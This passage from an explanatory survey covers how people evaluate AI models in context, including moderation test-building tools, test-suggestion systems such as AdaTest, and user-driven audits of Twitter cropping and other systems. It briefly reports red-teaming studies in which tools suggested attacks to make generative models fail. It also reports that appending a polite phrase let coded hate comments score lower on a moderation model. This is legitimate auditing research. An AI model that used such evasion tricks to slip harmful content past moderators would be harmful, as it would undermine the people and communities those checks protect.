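| Braking gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% |

They also clarified the requirements by setting limits on visibility and response time, and by stating how hard the car should brake when the detector's confidence is low.

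The 8% represents two collisions in 25 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger model's late braking to its slower processing, but this explanation also needs more support. The model took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 2 centimetres in that time, so either the delays built up over many images or something else contributed.

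REAL counts a failure only if it happens under the conditions the system is supposed to handle (*D*). The researchers considered their 50% fog setting plausible on real roads, so missed pedestrians counted as failures. If they had declared fog out of scope, those misses would not have counted, but the car would have been no safer in fog. An organisation using REAL therefore needs a rule about who may narrow *D* and a way to stop people using the system outside it.

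### Do these methods lead to better decisions?

Neither paper shows organisations or institutions deciding whether a model is good enough. Holmes and colleagues say that organisations still need to try context specification under ordinary limits on time, staff and money. Context specification depends on accurate internal documents and skilled interviewers, which many organisations lack.

REAL has at least been tested in an experiment, but without outside stakeholders. The researchers chose the goals and decided which failures mattered. They did not compare REAL with an ordinary development process, and the improvements came from familiar techniques such as retraining, which engineers might have tried without REAL.

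The Brazilian project gives some reason to think that a written brief would help, because writing one could have revealed early that nobody was responsible for the categories or had secured suitable servers. But a brief can't make a government treat a project as a priority. A fair test would be to give the method to some teams and not others, then track how many of their systems went into use, how many people stopped using them, and whether the systems helped the people they were meant for.

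### Can people set criteria before they see outputs?

Many developers would object that people can't say what they want from a model until they see what it produces. The Brazilian study offers some support for this, because officials could reject poor categories even when they couldn't define useful ones. In a related project on Brazil's climate plan, a ministry approved of the themes a prototype had produced, and the team then used that output as the standard for its own models.

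When Ferreira showed the government director a table of results, the director asked, "But do they only accept one tag?" The director also recalled earlier discussions of multiple tags, so the table may only have reminded them of an existing expectation. This pattern has weaker evidence than the study's others because Ferreira identified it while writing the paper and the second author did not review it.

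People who grade outputs often change their criteria as they go. Pregnancy Justice's staff did not tell developers that they wanted some of the false positives until the classifier was in use.

But the teams in these cases could have identified many of the missing criteria without seeing outputs. Before training a model, the Brazilian team could have asked who would use the categories, who had authority to approve them and which computers would run the software. Google's team could have asked what would happen to a patient whose photograph the system rejected. Both methods also allow for later discoveries, since a Context Brief lists what is still unknown and REAL lets a team rewrite its requirements after a failure.

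A team that revises its criteria may keep changing them until the model passes. Suppose a poor model has a 10% chance of meeting any one criterion. If the team tries ten unrelated criteria, the model has a 65% chance of meeting at least one. The team can guard against this by developing its criteria on one set of outputs and judging the model on a fresh set.

Ferreira and colleagues suggest adding a field to experiment reports for any requirement that the experiment reveals. They also recommend that teams agree early on how domain experts will review a sample, what result would be acceptable and how to evaluate the system once it is in use. For the Brazilian classifier, officials might require 80% of proposals to have suitable categories. A random sample of 200 would estimate that share to within about 6 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 80% from 70% but not from 77%. The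 team could then have some officials answer proposals with the categories and others without them, and compare how long each group took and how many proposals it overlooked.

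## How can people who know a setting build their own tests?

A random sample of outputs shows how often a model fails overall, but it may not contain the cases a domain expert worries about most. If one comment in 500 on a forum gives diet advice, about two-thirds of random samples of 200 comments will contain no diet advice. A moderator who wants to know how the model handles diet advice has to gather such comments, decide what should happen to each one and run the model on them.

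Kaleidoscope, a system Suresh and colleagues built at MIT, lets people build their own tests without programming. Users start from examples instead of a definition, because people can often recognise a comment that breaks a rule before they can say exactly what the rule covers.

### From a few comments to an example set

Kaleidoscope needs data from the deployment context. For each subreddit they studied, Suresh and colleagues loaded 10,000 comments that were still online and 5,000 that moderators had removed.

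The software uses a language model to convert each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Comments with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they share no words. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and the distance between two points shows how similar the comments are.

Suppose a user has chosen a set *S* of comments that illustrate one concept, and *v(x)* is the embedding of comment *x*. Kaleidoscope first averages the embeddings in the set:

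$$\mu = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} v(x)$$

It then retrieves the comments whose embeddings lie closest to μ, sorts them into clusters and lists the main words in each cluster. The user adds whole clusters or single comments. Every addition shifts the average, so the next search returns different comments. The user stops when the results become repetitive or go off topic. The added comments form an example set, a collection of real cases that represents one concept.

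Suresh and colleagues demonstrate this with insults aimed at the moderators of r/news. A search for "mods" returned three clusters: long discussions, anti-Islamic insults and short hostile remarks. They started a set called "insulting mods" from the second and third clusters. Later searches found complaints about censorship and deleted posts that a keyword search would have missed because they never used the word "mods". After four or five rounds, the set had 187 comments. The moderation model flagged only 64 of them (34.2%).

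If a user selects two very different kinds of insult, the average of their embeddings can fall between them, near comments that resemble neither. Splitting the set in two solves this, but the user has to notice the problem. The language model behind the embeddings also limits what a user finds. If it places a coded insult far from the open ones, the search won't return it unless the user already knows the code.

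### Five kinds of test

The "insulting mods" test is an output test, which measures how often the model gives the output the user wants. If *A* is the example set, *f(x)* is the model's decision and *y\** is the decision the user wants, the result is

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y^*]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the decision is the desired one and 0 otherwise.

The other four tests use the model's score *s(x)*, its estimated probability that a comment should go. A concept-level test compares the average scores of two example sets, *A* and *B*. An instance-level test edits every comment in one set and measures the average change, with *t(x)* standing for the edited comment:

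$$\Delta_{\text{concept}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} s(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} s(x)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{instance}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A}\left[s(t(x)) - s(x)\right]$$

At either level, the user can expect no real difference (invariance) or a difference in a particular direction (directionality). With δ as the smallest difference that matters, and *d* as 1 for an expected rise and −1 for an expected fall, the model passes if

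$$\text{invariance: } |\Delta| < \delta \qquad\qquad \text{directionality: } d\,\Delta > \delta$$

| | Invariance | Directionality |
|---|---|---|
| Concept level | Xenophobic and sexist attacks get similar scores | Xenophobic attacks score higher than civil discussion |
| Instance level | Adding "lol" to xenophobic attacks barely changes their scores | Adding an insult to civil comments raises their scores |

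The invariance formulas printed in Suresh's thesis omit the absolute-value bars, so a model would pass the test despite a huge difference in one direction. The two directional formulas there also use opposite inequality signs, but the accompanying examples make the intention clear.

Kaleidoscope uses a t-test to check whether a difference in scores could easily be due to chance. Concept-level tests compare two independent groups, and instance-level tests compare each comment with its own edited version. A small example set can make an unfair model look consistent, because a real difference may not reach statistical significance. The average change can also hide problems. If adding "lol" raised half the scores by 0.3 and lowered the other half by 0.3, the average change would be zero, but Kaleidoscope's plot of the individual changes would show both shifts.

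Instance-level tests compare a comment with an edited copy, so any difference in score must come from the edit, but the edited comment may be unlike anything people write. For example, replacing "Jewish" with "Asian" in an anti-Semitic comment seldom produces a typical anti-Asian one. Concept-level tests compare two sets of real comments, but the sets may also differ in length or tone, which makes the cause of a difference in scores harder to identify.

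### One model, four failure rates

Some forums ban subjects that aren't offensive in themselves. The subreddit r/funny bans political comments, and Suresh and colleagues tested whether a moderation model would flag them. They built the test with Kaleidoscope and with two older tools made for developers.

The first tool Suresh and colleagues used was CheckList, which generates test sentences by filling in blanks in templates. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues developed it and describe it in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (2020). Suresh and colleagues listed politicians' names and had a language model suggest nouns and adjectives to describe them. Combining the names with these words produced 30,600 sentences. A second group of templates, about political groups and their views, produced 8,800 more.

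The other tool, *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), selects real cases with filters written in a small query language. A filter for politicians' names found 124 comments, including one from someone who had missed Donald Trump's cameo in a film. With Kaleidoscope, the researchers began with a search for "Trump" and ended up with 272 comments, some of which named no politician.

| How the researchers built the test | Test cases | Political comments the model missed |
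|---|---|---|
| CheckList templates | 30,600 and 8,800 generated sentences | 99% and 86% |
| Errudite filter | 124 real comments | 80% |
| Kaleidoscope example set | 272 real comments | 66% |

The tests used the same model but different mixes of comments, and a test's failure rate depends on that mix, just as a site's accuracy does. Suppose a model misses 99% of calm political comments but only 40% of aggressive ones, because it learned to detect abuse rather than politics. Its failure rate would be 99% on a test made up entirely of calm political comments, but 66% if 56% of the comments were aggressive. Suresh and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results, since people who bring politics into r/funny may often do so with an insult.

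A developer who wants to know whether the model recognises politics as a reason to remove a comment should look at the template results. They show that it hardly does, at least for the kinds of sentences the templates produce. The Errudite result shows how often the model misses comments that name certain politicians. For a moderator of r/funny, 66% is the most useful of the four figures because it comes from a varied set of comments that people posted there.

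Even so, 66% probably underestimates the rate for all political comments on r/funny. The researchers chose which clusters to include and put "detailed political issue discussions" in a separate set, which may have left the main set with more of the aggressive comments. Removed comments also made up a third of the data, although Reddit moderators typically remove only about 5%. A moderator who needs the true rate could read a random sample of recent comments, pick out the political ones and count how many the model flags. The template sets' size doesn't make them more reliable for this purpose, since 30,600 variations on a few sentence patterns test only those patterns.

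Templates can also expose weaknesses that tests on real data miss. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues tested two research models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The models misread only 8.5% and 6.1% of film-review sentences containing a negation, but 74% and 30% of template sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." A company that expects such sentences from its customers should worry about the template result, while one whose customers write like film reviewers can rely more on the film-review result.

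### Do precise definitions help?

An Errudite filter has an exact meaning, so anyone who runs it on the same data gets the same cases, whereas a Kaleidoscope set is only as clear as the user's idea of what belongs in it. But people still have to turn their idea into a filter, and they can write different filters for the same idea. When Wu and colleagues asked experts to reproduce a group of errors from the same written description in a published analysis, the experts' groups covered anywhere from 13.8% to 45.2% of all the model's errors.

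Their study also shows why a test should include cases the model gets right. Four of ten experts thought that a question-answering model was often distracted by names of the same type as the answer, such as a second person in a passage, and 192 errors fitted this idea. But when the researchers counted correct answers too, they found that the model was exactly right on 79% of questions with such distractors, compared with 68% overall.

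Wu and colleagues then replaced the distracting name with a meaningless symbol in each of the 192 errors, and the model got 48% of them right. Distractors therefore caused many of these errors, even though passages containing them were not unusually hard for the model. The researchers had to examine both the group and the edits to find this out.

Most of CheckList's benefit may have come from its list of abilities to test, such as handling negation and the order of events, rather than from its templates. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues asked 18 people with experience of language technology to spend two hours looking for faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received the list, and six received both the list and the templates. On average, those working unaided found 2.2 faults they considered worth investigating, those with the list found 5.5, and those with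 both found 6.2, though the groups were small. A forum could easily try the same approach by giving its moderators a list of rules and recent disputes to test.

### What Reddit users found

Suresh and colleagues had ten Reddit users and three moderators each use Kaleidoscope for about an hour. The researchers loaded comments from a subreddit each person knew and asked them to imagine that the subreddit was considering automated moderation. Participants could test two models: Detoxify, trained on Wikipedia comments, and one from TweetNLP, trained on tweets.

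Participants took 3 to 12 minutes to build an example set, and the average set had 122 comments. Reading real comments often changed what they were looking for. A woman collecting attacks on liberals noticed the abbreviation "SJW" (short for "social justice warrior") in the results and searched for that next. Another participant began with a set on racism and split it into two, one of open abuse and one of racist views presented as long arguments.

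They usually added whole clusters after skimming them, so some comments probably ended up in the wrong set. This can make a model look worse than it is. If 10% of the comments in a set don't break the rule, a model that makes no mistakes will appear to fail on 10% of the set.

One participant tested comments about piracy, which he considered an important problem in r/movies, and the model flagged only 8% of them. It flagged 98% of the personal attacks he tested. He doubted that the model would suit r/movies but thought it might help in another subreddit he moderated, where most removed comments were insults.

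The percentage of a forum's rule-breaking comments that the model catches depends on how common each kind is. If personal attacks made up 80% of them and piracy the other 20%, the model would catch 80% overall. If attacks made up 40% and piracy 60%, it would catch 44%. Kaleidoscope's example sets don't reflect how common each kind is, because users choose what goes into them. A moderator would have to estimate that from the forum's removal records or a random sample of its comments.

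Others welcomed results that a developer might consider poor. A moderator of r/TIFU, where people tell stories about their own blunders, collected 85 comments that accused a storyteller of making things up. The model flagged 63% or 65% of them (Suresh and colleagues give both figures). The moderator thought the model was "outperforming all the moderators out there". Another participant said that a model with 80% accuracy on disrespectful comments was less accurate than hoped but still worth using alongside a human moderator.

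These judgements make sense if a person checks what the model flags, but they rest on half of the evidence, because an output test on comments that should be removed measures recall and not false alarms. Software that flagged every comment on the forum would score 100%. Before adopting the model, the r/TIFU moderator would also need to test it on acceptable comments, preferably including sceptical but polite ones, to see how many it flags by mistake.

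### Small edits and real attacks

Only four participants tried tests that compare scores, but they found some of the most serious problems. One added "thanks for reading" to every comment in a set of coded white supremacist messages. This lowered Detoxify's predicted probability of removal by 21%, so a polite ending could help such a comment avoid removal. The TweetNLP model's score did not change, and the participant wanted to look into that model further.

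Another participant added "Yes, I'm gay" to harmless comments. The predicted probability of removal rose by 26.2% with Detoxify and by 52.4% with TweetNLP. TweetNLP, which had resisted the polite ending, was twice as sensitive to this phrase. A forum choosing between the two would have to decide which weakness would hurt its members more, or reject both.

In one case, a concept-level test and an instance-level test gave different results. A participant built a set of homophobic attacks and a set of transphobic attacks and expected the model to treat them alike. Replacing "gay" with "trans" in the homophobic set did not significantly change the scores. But the model was 25.3% less likely to flag attacks in the transphobic set than those in the homophobic set.

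Both results can be true, because the model may respond similarly to the two words while missing other language used in transphobic attacks. The participant liked the first result but had reservations about using the model, because the second came from real comments. However, the participant had assembled both sets, and if the transphobic comments were milder, that could also explain part of the gap. Another member could help settle this by rating the severity of a mixed sample without knowing which set each comment came from.

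### How far the Kaleidoscope results go

The study shows that people without a testing background can build detailed tests in an hour, but not that they make better decisions as a result. Suresh and colleagues chose not to measure trust or changes in behaviour because they thought these would take longer use to observe. The study also had no comparison group that assessed the models in another way, and no one checked whether the models did better in the forums where participants thought they would.

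All 13 participants worked on comment moderation, but only three were moderators, and Suresh and colleagues recruited some of the 13 through university networks. The researchers also wrote the CheckList and Errudite tests for r/funny themselves, and a specialist in either tool might have written better ones.

The method works badly for concepts that are rare in the data. Someone who wanted positive discussions of LGBT topics in r/funny kept getting negative comments, because those were much more common there. Others had trouble with China and celebrity news. A forum's records also can't contain a type of abuse that has not yet appeared there. Suresh and colleagues suggest using comments from another forum when this happens, though those comments may follow different norms.

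Participants also found some comments hard to judge without the surrounding conversation, which the researchers had left out because the models did not see it either. This keeps the comparison fair to the models, but a moderator who normally reads the whole thread might judge those comments differently.

### Tests for images and sound

Kaleidoscope's method could in principle work for other data, but its developers tried it only on text. *Zeno* (2023) describes a more general tool that divides a dataset into slices, which are groups of cases that share a recorded feature, such as the loudness of an audio clip. A programmer first connects the model and writes functions that compute these features. Colleagues who don't program can then create slices and set a minimum score for each, which every new version of the model must meet.

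The researchers designed Zeno after interviewing 18 people who develop or manage machine learning systems. All 18 said they tried to raise overall scores and also checked their models on real uses. Ten built special test sets for suspected problems, but none of them had a standard tool for doing so. Twelve worked in teams that received user complaints through customer service. These complaints were hard to reproduce because they were often single cases with vague descriptions.

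Four people then tried Zeno on real models. One, who was not a medical expert, was auditing a breast cancer detector that was about 80% accurate and asked imaging researchers which features of a scan might matter. The researchers recommended software for measuring such features, and its measurements showed that the model did much worse on denser tissue, where human radiologists also struggle. In another case, a developer confirmed that a model for detecting which way a speaker was facing did well at up to 3 metres but much worse at 5.

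Each person worked with Zeno for an hour or less, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the tool added. Slices also depend on which features are recorded. In the cancer example, the auditor could not have made a slice for tissue density if nobody had suggested measuring it. Kaleidoscope users can collect cases that have no recorded feature in common, but they have to look at the cases themselves.

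### When a language model suggests the tests

Kaleidoscope and Zeno search existing data. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, which has a language model write new test cases. The user starts with a few tests on a topic. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt, generates between 25 and 150 new ones, runs them through the model under test and shows the user those most likely to be failures. The user keeps the valid ones, and AdaTest uses them in later prompts, so its suggestions move towards failures the user cares about.

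In one example, the model under test correctly rated "This is not good" as negative. AdaTest then suggested increasingly elaborate versions until it reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model rated as positive with 94% confidence.

Ten experts tested two models with AdaTest and with CheckList, and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Ribeiro and Lundberg also recruited 24 people with no technical background, half progressive and half conservative, to look for acceptable political statements that a toxicity model would wrongly flag. For each topic, the participants wrote their own statements for five minutes while seeing the model's scores, then used AdaTest for ten minutes. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

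Since testers always used AdaTest second, some of the gain could be due to practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of at most 2.5, which would still leave AdaTest about four times as productive. The failures found with AdaTest were also more varied. A bilingual tester looking for gender mistakes in translations from English to Portuguese found 4 unaided and 32 with AdaTest. The unaided attempts used 15 subjects, all family members or professions, while the failures found with AdaTest involved 30.

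Every participant in the political test also wrote statements on behalf of the other side. Six other people then judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements written for their own side. They accepted statements by people who shared their views about twice as often as statements by people playing a role. A language model can supply more test sentences, but someone outside a community may still choose the wrong ones.

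AdaTest is good for finding failures but not for measuring how common they are. It shows users the suggestions most likely to fail, so the failure rate among saved tests is high by design. A forum that found 50 failures with AdaTest would still need real comments to learn how often members meet such failures.

Some evidence suggests that the failures AdaTest finds are worth fixing. A company team was building a model to spot tasks in emails and meeting notes, and had already used CheckList and extra training data written by GPT-3, an early large language model. A team member then spent about three hours finding failures with AdaTest and retraining the model on them. Its F1 score on two new datasets rose from about 66 to 77 out of 100. Several repairs caused new errors at first, so the team had to test again after each one. For example, after the model was taught to recognise "the experiment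 will be run next week" as a task, it began to flag plain descriptions of events.

### Letting people steer

AdaTest's users steered the suggestions indirectly, by choosing a topic, supplying the first tests, and keeping and sorting the valid suggestions. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) added ways to ask for tests directly. They watched six researchers who study harm from algorithms and turned the researchers' strategies into prompts that less experienced testers could adapt. The new version, AdaTest++, also displays the topics tested so far and adds a "Not sure" label to the existing "Pass" and "Fail".

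Six staff members at a technology company each used the tool for half an hour. Three tested a Microsoft model that rates text as positive, negative or neutral, and three tested a question-answering bot based on GPT-3. They found about 0.83 failures a minute. The tool's language model generated 80% of the failures found in the Microsoft model and 64% of those found in the bot. Some failures involved subjects that earlier research had seldom covered, such as Catholicism, abortion and gun control.

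These shares do not show that people would have missed the failures on their own, because nobody did the same tasks without suggestions. They also understate what people contributed. People testing the bot began with questions from their own lives, and one thought to ask about arithmetic after seeing a child's textbook nearby. The language model's suggestions became more useful later, when they led to surprising answers that people then investigated.

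The "Not sure" option revealed cases that the failure criterion did not settle. People testing the bot chose it about six times each, for example when the bot named the Alps as the most popular place for a skiing holiday. In the other task, testers could not decide whether "She is a single mother who is working to support her children" should count as positive. An organisation could collect such cases and settle them before calculating a score, instead of forcing testers to guess.

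### Do suggestions reveal what people miss?

Recent tools apply similar ideas to chatbots and image generators. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied people who tried to make a generative model fail while using a tool that suggested attacks. Twenty-four participants said the suggestions helped them consider attacks they might not have thought of. One said it was hard to be creative enough in a limited time. Ten said their own prompts were more creative or effective than the tool's.

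Suggestions can also narrow a search. One participant started writing prompts in the tool's style. People who already had an idea were particularly at risk, because the suggestions could pull them towards the tool's forms of attack. But people with access to suggestions succeeded with 12.9% of the prompts they wrote themselves, a higher rate than people working without the tool. They may have learned useful tactics from it, though the comparison does not isolate that effect.

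*Vipera* (2025) describes a tool that suggests what to check in sets of generated images. Five participants thought its suggestions might eventually become repetitive or stop making sense. Few found it useful to customise the suggestions with keywords, and participants preferred a system that would anticipate what they wanted. Such a system would save effort but give people less control over what they test, which was the problem AdaTest++ tried to solve.

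People may also notice more harms when a tool helps them compare outputs. A picture of a doctor, for example, may look unremarkable until it appears next to pictures of nurses. In *WeAudit* (2025), users examined images from different prompts side by side and found harms they had not noticed before. Of the 164 reports they submitted, 74% compared outputs from more than one prompt.

The best evidence that suggestions uncover failures people would otherwise miss still comes from AdaTest's comparisons, which used older models and short sessions. Language models have improved greatly since then and can probably write more varied tests. But counting failures gives each one equal weight, whereas contextual risk also depends on how often each one occurs in a setting and how much harm it does there. For example, ten new failures that a forum's members will never encounter matter less to its moderators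 than one that happens every day.

A forum could get much of the benefit and reduce the risk of anchoring by having its moderators work in stages. They would first write down their own worries and build example sets from real comments, then ask a language model for cases they had not considered. A moderator who had not yet seen the suggestions could judge which were realistic, and the forum could estimate how often those cases occur by checking a random sample of its comments.

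## What do everyday users find that professional auditors miss?

People also find failures just by using a product. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, tweeted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague whose face Zoom had failed to recognise. The screenshot showed both men, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin.

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase to describe how users detect, investigate and make sense of a system's harmful behaviour through ordinary use. An audit here is any formal or informal attempt to find out whether a system behaves in a socially harmful way, for instance by treating people worse because of their race or gender. Professional auditors, such as a company's own testers or outside researchers, usually decide beforehand what to look for.

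### From one cropped photograph to a changed product

Twitter cropped its previews with a model that predicted which part of a picture people were most likely to look at. Madland suspected that skin colour affected the crop. To check, he swapped the two men's positions and posted the picture again, but the preview still showed him.

Other users then ran their own tests. One put Barack Obama at one end of a long image and Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the cause was the color of their ties, red for McConnell and blue for Obama, but the preview still showed McConnell after a user swapped the ties. People also varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and tried cartoon characters and dogs.

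Twitter had said it tested the model for bias before using it. It then apologised, and in May 2021 it removed the cropping algorithm and began showing people a preview of each picture before they posted it (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023, *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*). The company also published the cropping code and held a competition to find further biases in it.

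The Obama test ruled out position and tie colour as explanations, but one pair of faces can't establish a racial bias. A model unaffected by race would still select the white face in about half of such pairs, and people may be more likely to share those results. Showing a bias takes many pairs, chosen before anyone sees the outcome. One user started such an experiment, with a program that tweeted photographs of Black and white men side by side. Li and colleagues add that the users' findings prompted experts to measure how differently the model treated racial and gender groups.

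A single output is sometimes enough to justify a fix. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as "gorillas", users didn't have to show that this happened more often to Black people than to white people. Shen and colleagues call this kind of check instance-based auditing.

### Why professional tests miss problems

Auditors can miss a problem because they don't use the product as its customers do. Shen and colleagues think this happened at Twitter, whose team had not anticipated how people would use the cropping feature. They also cite a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. After the launch, users pointed out that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. The developers could have recognised this mistake, but they had not looked for it.

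Other mistakes are hard to recognise without local knowledge. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people from nine technology companies who had involved users in audits. One worked on a language product whose developers didn't speak the language or know its idioms. Another interviewee's team had used fictional profiles to imagine how Black artists would see its recommendations, but found that the profiles only reflected what the team already believed.

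People's experiences of harm also guide what they investigate. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher, found that the face-analysis software she needed for an engineering project would not detect her face unless she wore a white mask. Latanya Sweeney, a professor, searched for her name and saw an advertisement that linked it with an arrest record. Both later ran formal audits.

The users who find problems may also be experts. Li and colleagues found that seven of the ten people who tweeted most about Twitter's cropping had a research or technical background. The important difference may therefore be whether people rely on a system or only test it, since an expert can rely on a system as well as test it.

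Users also have an advantage in numbers. If a problem appears once in 10,000 uses, a team that runs 1,000 tests has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a million uses will produce about 100 examples. Running more tests could partly make up for this, but only if the team recognises the problem when it appears.

### How participants divide the work

Li and colleagues collected 17,984 tweets about the cropping model and three other systems. ImageNet Roulette, an art project, let people upload photographs and see the labels a model gave them, which were often offensive. Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as European paintings, often turned people of colour white. Some married couples said that Apple Card, a credit card, offered men much higher limits than women.

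The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand into five roles and trained a classifier to sort the rest.

| What the tweet did | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested a cause or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Shared evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Spread information | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Gave wider context | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
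| Reacted emotionally | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

The classifier was 88% accurate, so the smallest percentages could be mostly misclassifications. Still, what users did clearly varied by case. Apple Card users mainly shared news articles, while Portrait AI users posted their portraits, often without meaning to audit anything.

Most people contributed a single tweet. In the cropping case, 10,160 people posted 11,323 tweets, and only about 6% of the people posted more than once. Suggestions and evidence made up 15% of the tweets, but that was still about 1,700. The people who posted most were seldom those whose posts spread furthest. In each of the other three cases, only one account was in the top ten for both number of posts and spread.

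Li and colleagues argue that spreading the news and expressing outrage seem especially important for getting a response. An earlier complaint about the same feature fits this view. In January 2019, a user noticed that Twitter's preview of a picture of two men and two women had cropped out both women's heads. Few people joined in, and the complaint led to no change. But the two complaints also differed in subject and timing, so attention may not be the only reason for their different outcomes.

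### When users are wrong

How much publicity a complaint gets is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

| Company | What users suspected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | The site inflated the scores of bad hotels | True: the lowest possible answers still gave 2.5 out of 10. The complaint got little publicity, but the site later lowered the minimum to 1 |
| Yelp | The site hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising | Nobody proved it. Business owners filed nearly 700 lawsuits, none successful |
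| Apple Card | The lender gave women lower credit limits | New York's financial regulator found no illegal discrimination |

Booking.com users could test their suspicion by filling in a form and looking at the score. Business owners on Yelp could see which reviews disappeared but not why. Other users suggested that the site was filtering out reviewers who looked fake.

The Apple Card complaint began with David Heinemeier Hansson, a software developer whose credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. The bank said it did not collect applicants' gender, but a model can still treat women worse by using other information that differs between men and women. The regulator blamed how the companies handled the launch, while a technology journalist argued that the regulator's investigation fell well short of modern auditing standards.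 It is therefore unclear whether the complaint identified a real failure or was a false alarm.

These cases can't show how often users' suspicions are right, because Shen and colleagues collected their 15 examples from well-known incidents and searches of news and social media. A suspicion that one person posted and nobody shared is unlikely to be among them.

### From 20 ratings to an audit report

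In an end-user audit, people without technical training lead an investigation of a system's harmful behaviour. One person's complaint about a few comments provides little evidence of how a moderation system treats thousands of others. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool built to help people investigate a whole system.

A user first rates how toxic 20 comments are. IndieLabel then trains a model of that person's views, which takes about 30 seconds, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. It uses collaborative filtering, a technique also used to recommend films. The annotators who labelled the training data for the system being tested each rated many comments, and IndieLabel uses their individual ratings instead of the majority label. If a user's 20 ratings resemble those of certain annotators, the software can use those annotators'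 other ratings to predict how toxic the user would find other comments.

IndieLabel then compares these predictions with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. A chart shows how closely the two agree, and the tool highlights the topics where they differ most. The user reviews the likely errors, chooses examples and writes a report explaining the problem to the developers.

A mistaken prediction can look like a disagreement between the user and the detector. Let *g* be the share of comments on which the user really disagrees with the detector, and *h* the share on which IndieLabel predicts the user's view wrongly. If there are two categories and wrong predictions are equally common on all comments, then

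$$\text{apparent disagreement} = g(1-h) + (1-g)h$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the user disagrees on 10% of comments and the predictions are wrong on 15%. The audit would show disagreement on 22% of comments, but only about 39% of those disagreements would be real. Users should therefore read each comment before including it in a report. The comments they have read are also better evidence than the overall percentage on the chart.

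Seventeen people without technical training audited Perspective API. They found problems that formal audits had already identified and others that had received less attention. For example, they reported that it flagged too few comments containing veiled hate that reinforces stigma, and too many containing slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Members of those groups often disagree about reclaimed slurs, so a report about them represents its author's view and not necessarily the community's.

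The participants examined a system that experts had already studied, so their findings are better evidence than the Twitter cases that ordinary users can add to an expert audit. But Lam and colleagues compared these findings with earlier audits, not with those of experts using IndieLabel for the same length of time, so an expert might have found the same problems with the tool's help. *Anyone Can Audit!*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, announced a public version of IndieLabel, released with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance.

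### Reports about generated images

A toxicity detector gives each comment a score, which makes disagreements easy to find. An image generator can produce any number of pictures, and users have to decide which prompts to try and explain what is wrong with the results. *WeAudit* presents a system meant to help them do this by letting them compare images side by side. Using it, 45 students produced 164 reports. The researchers then asked 84 crowd workers to check the reports and ten industry practitioners to give feedback.

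The researchers concluded that the system helped users describe harms in ways that practitioners could act on. But dozens of the reports were unclear, which would leave a developer guessing about what to fix. Users also tagged most harms as related to race or gender. This might reflect the generator's worst faults or just the ones students already knew to look for, so a company couldn't use the tags to tell which harms were most common.

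The crowd workers rejected a few understandable reports, which is a risk with any check that relies on majority opinion. Suppose only one person in ten would recognise a particular harm. A panel of three would confirm it by majority vote about 3% of the time. If a single "yes" were enough to send the report to a specialist, it would be sent 27% of the time with three people and 65% with ten, though more mistaken reports would get through too. A company could instead ask people from the group that the report concerns.

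### Why companies leave reports unused

Even a clear and accurate report may not lead to change. All 12 people Deng and colleagues interviewed said they needed clear numbers to persuade managers and colleagues. When developers asked one of them what percentage of users thought their recommendations were bad, the interviewee could offer only "a complex story". A product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive".

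User reports rarely provide such numbers. One interviewee said that in ordinary crowd work, a team would discard the answers of someone who always contradicted everyone else. In an audit, that person may be the only one who noticed a harm. Another interviewee didn't know how to find the most valuable information among thousands of reports.

Individual users' experiences can also persuade people whom statistics do not. Five interviewees had involved users partly to collect quotes that would help them argue for changes. One said that business owners responded far better to customers' bad experiences than to graphs.

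Six interviewees worried about publicity. One company had invited users to test its models, and some posted the worst results on social media instead of reporting them. Users might do this because public pressure can get results, as it did in the Twitter case. Deng and colleagues suggest an arrangement from computer security, in which people who find a flaw keep it private for an agreed period, then publish it if the company has not fixed it.

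Companies also pay more attention to some users than to others. One interviewee said a complaint from a major research institute would take priority over one from a single user at a community college, and called this "yelling power". Another said data scientists wanted large amounts of evidence before they would approve studies with a new community, but there was little evidence because the company had never considered these people as users.

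Privacy rules made it hard to find out who the auditors were, so a team often couldn't tell whose perspectives were missing. Teams also struggled to guide users without passing on their own blind spots. Asking users "is this output biased against women?" may produce clearer reports, but it can also keep them from noticing other problems.

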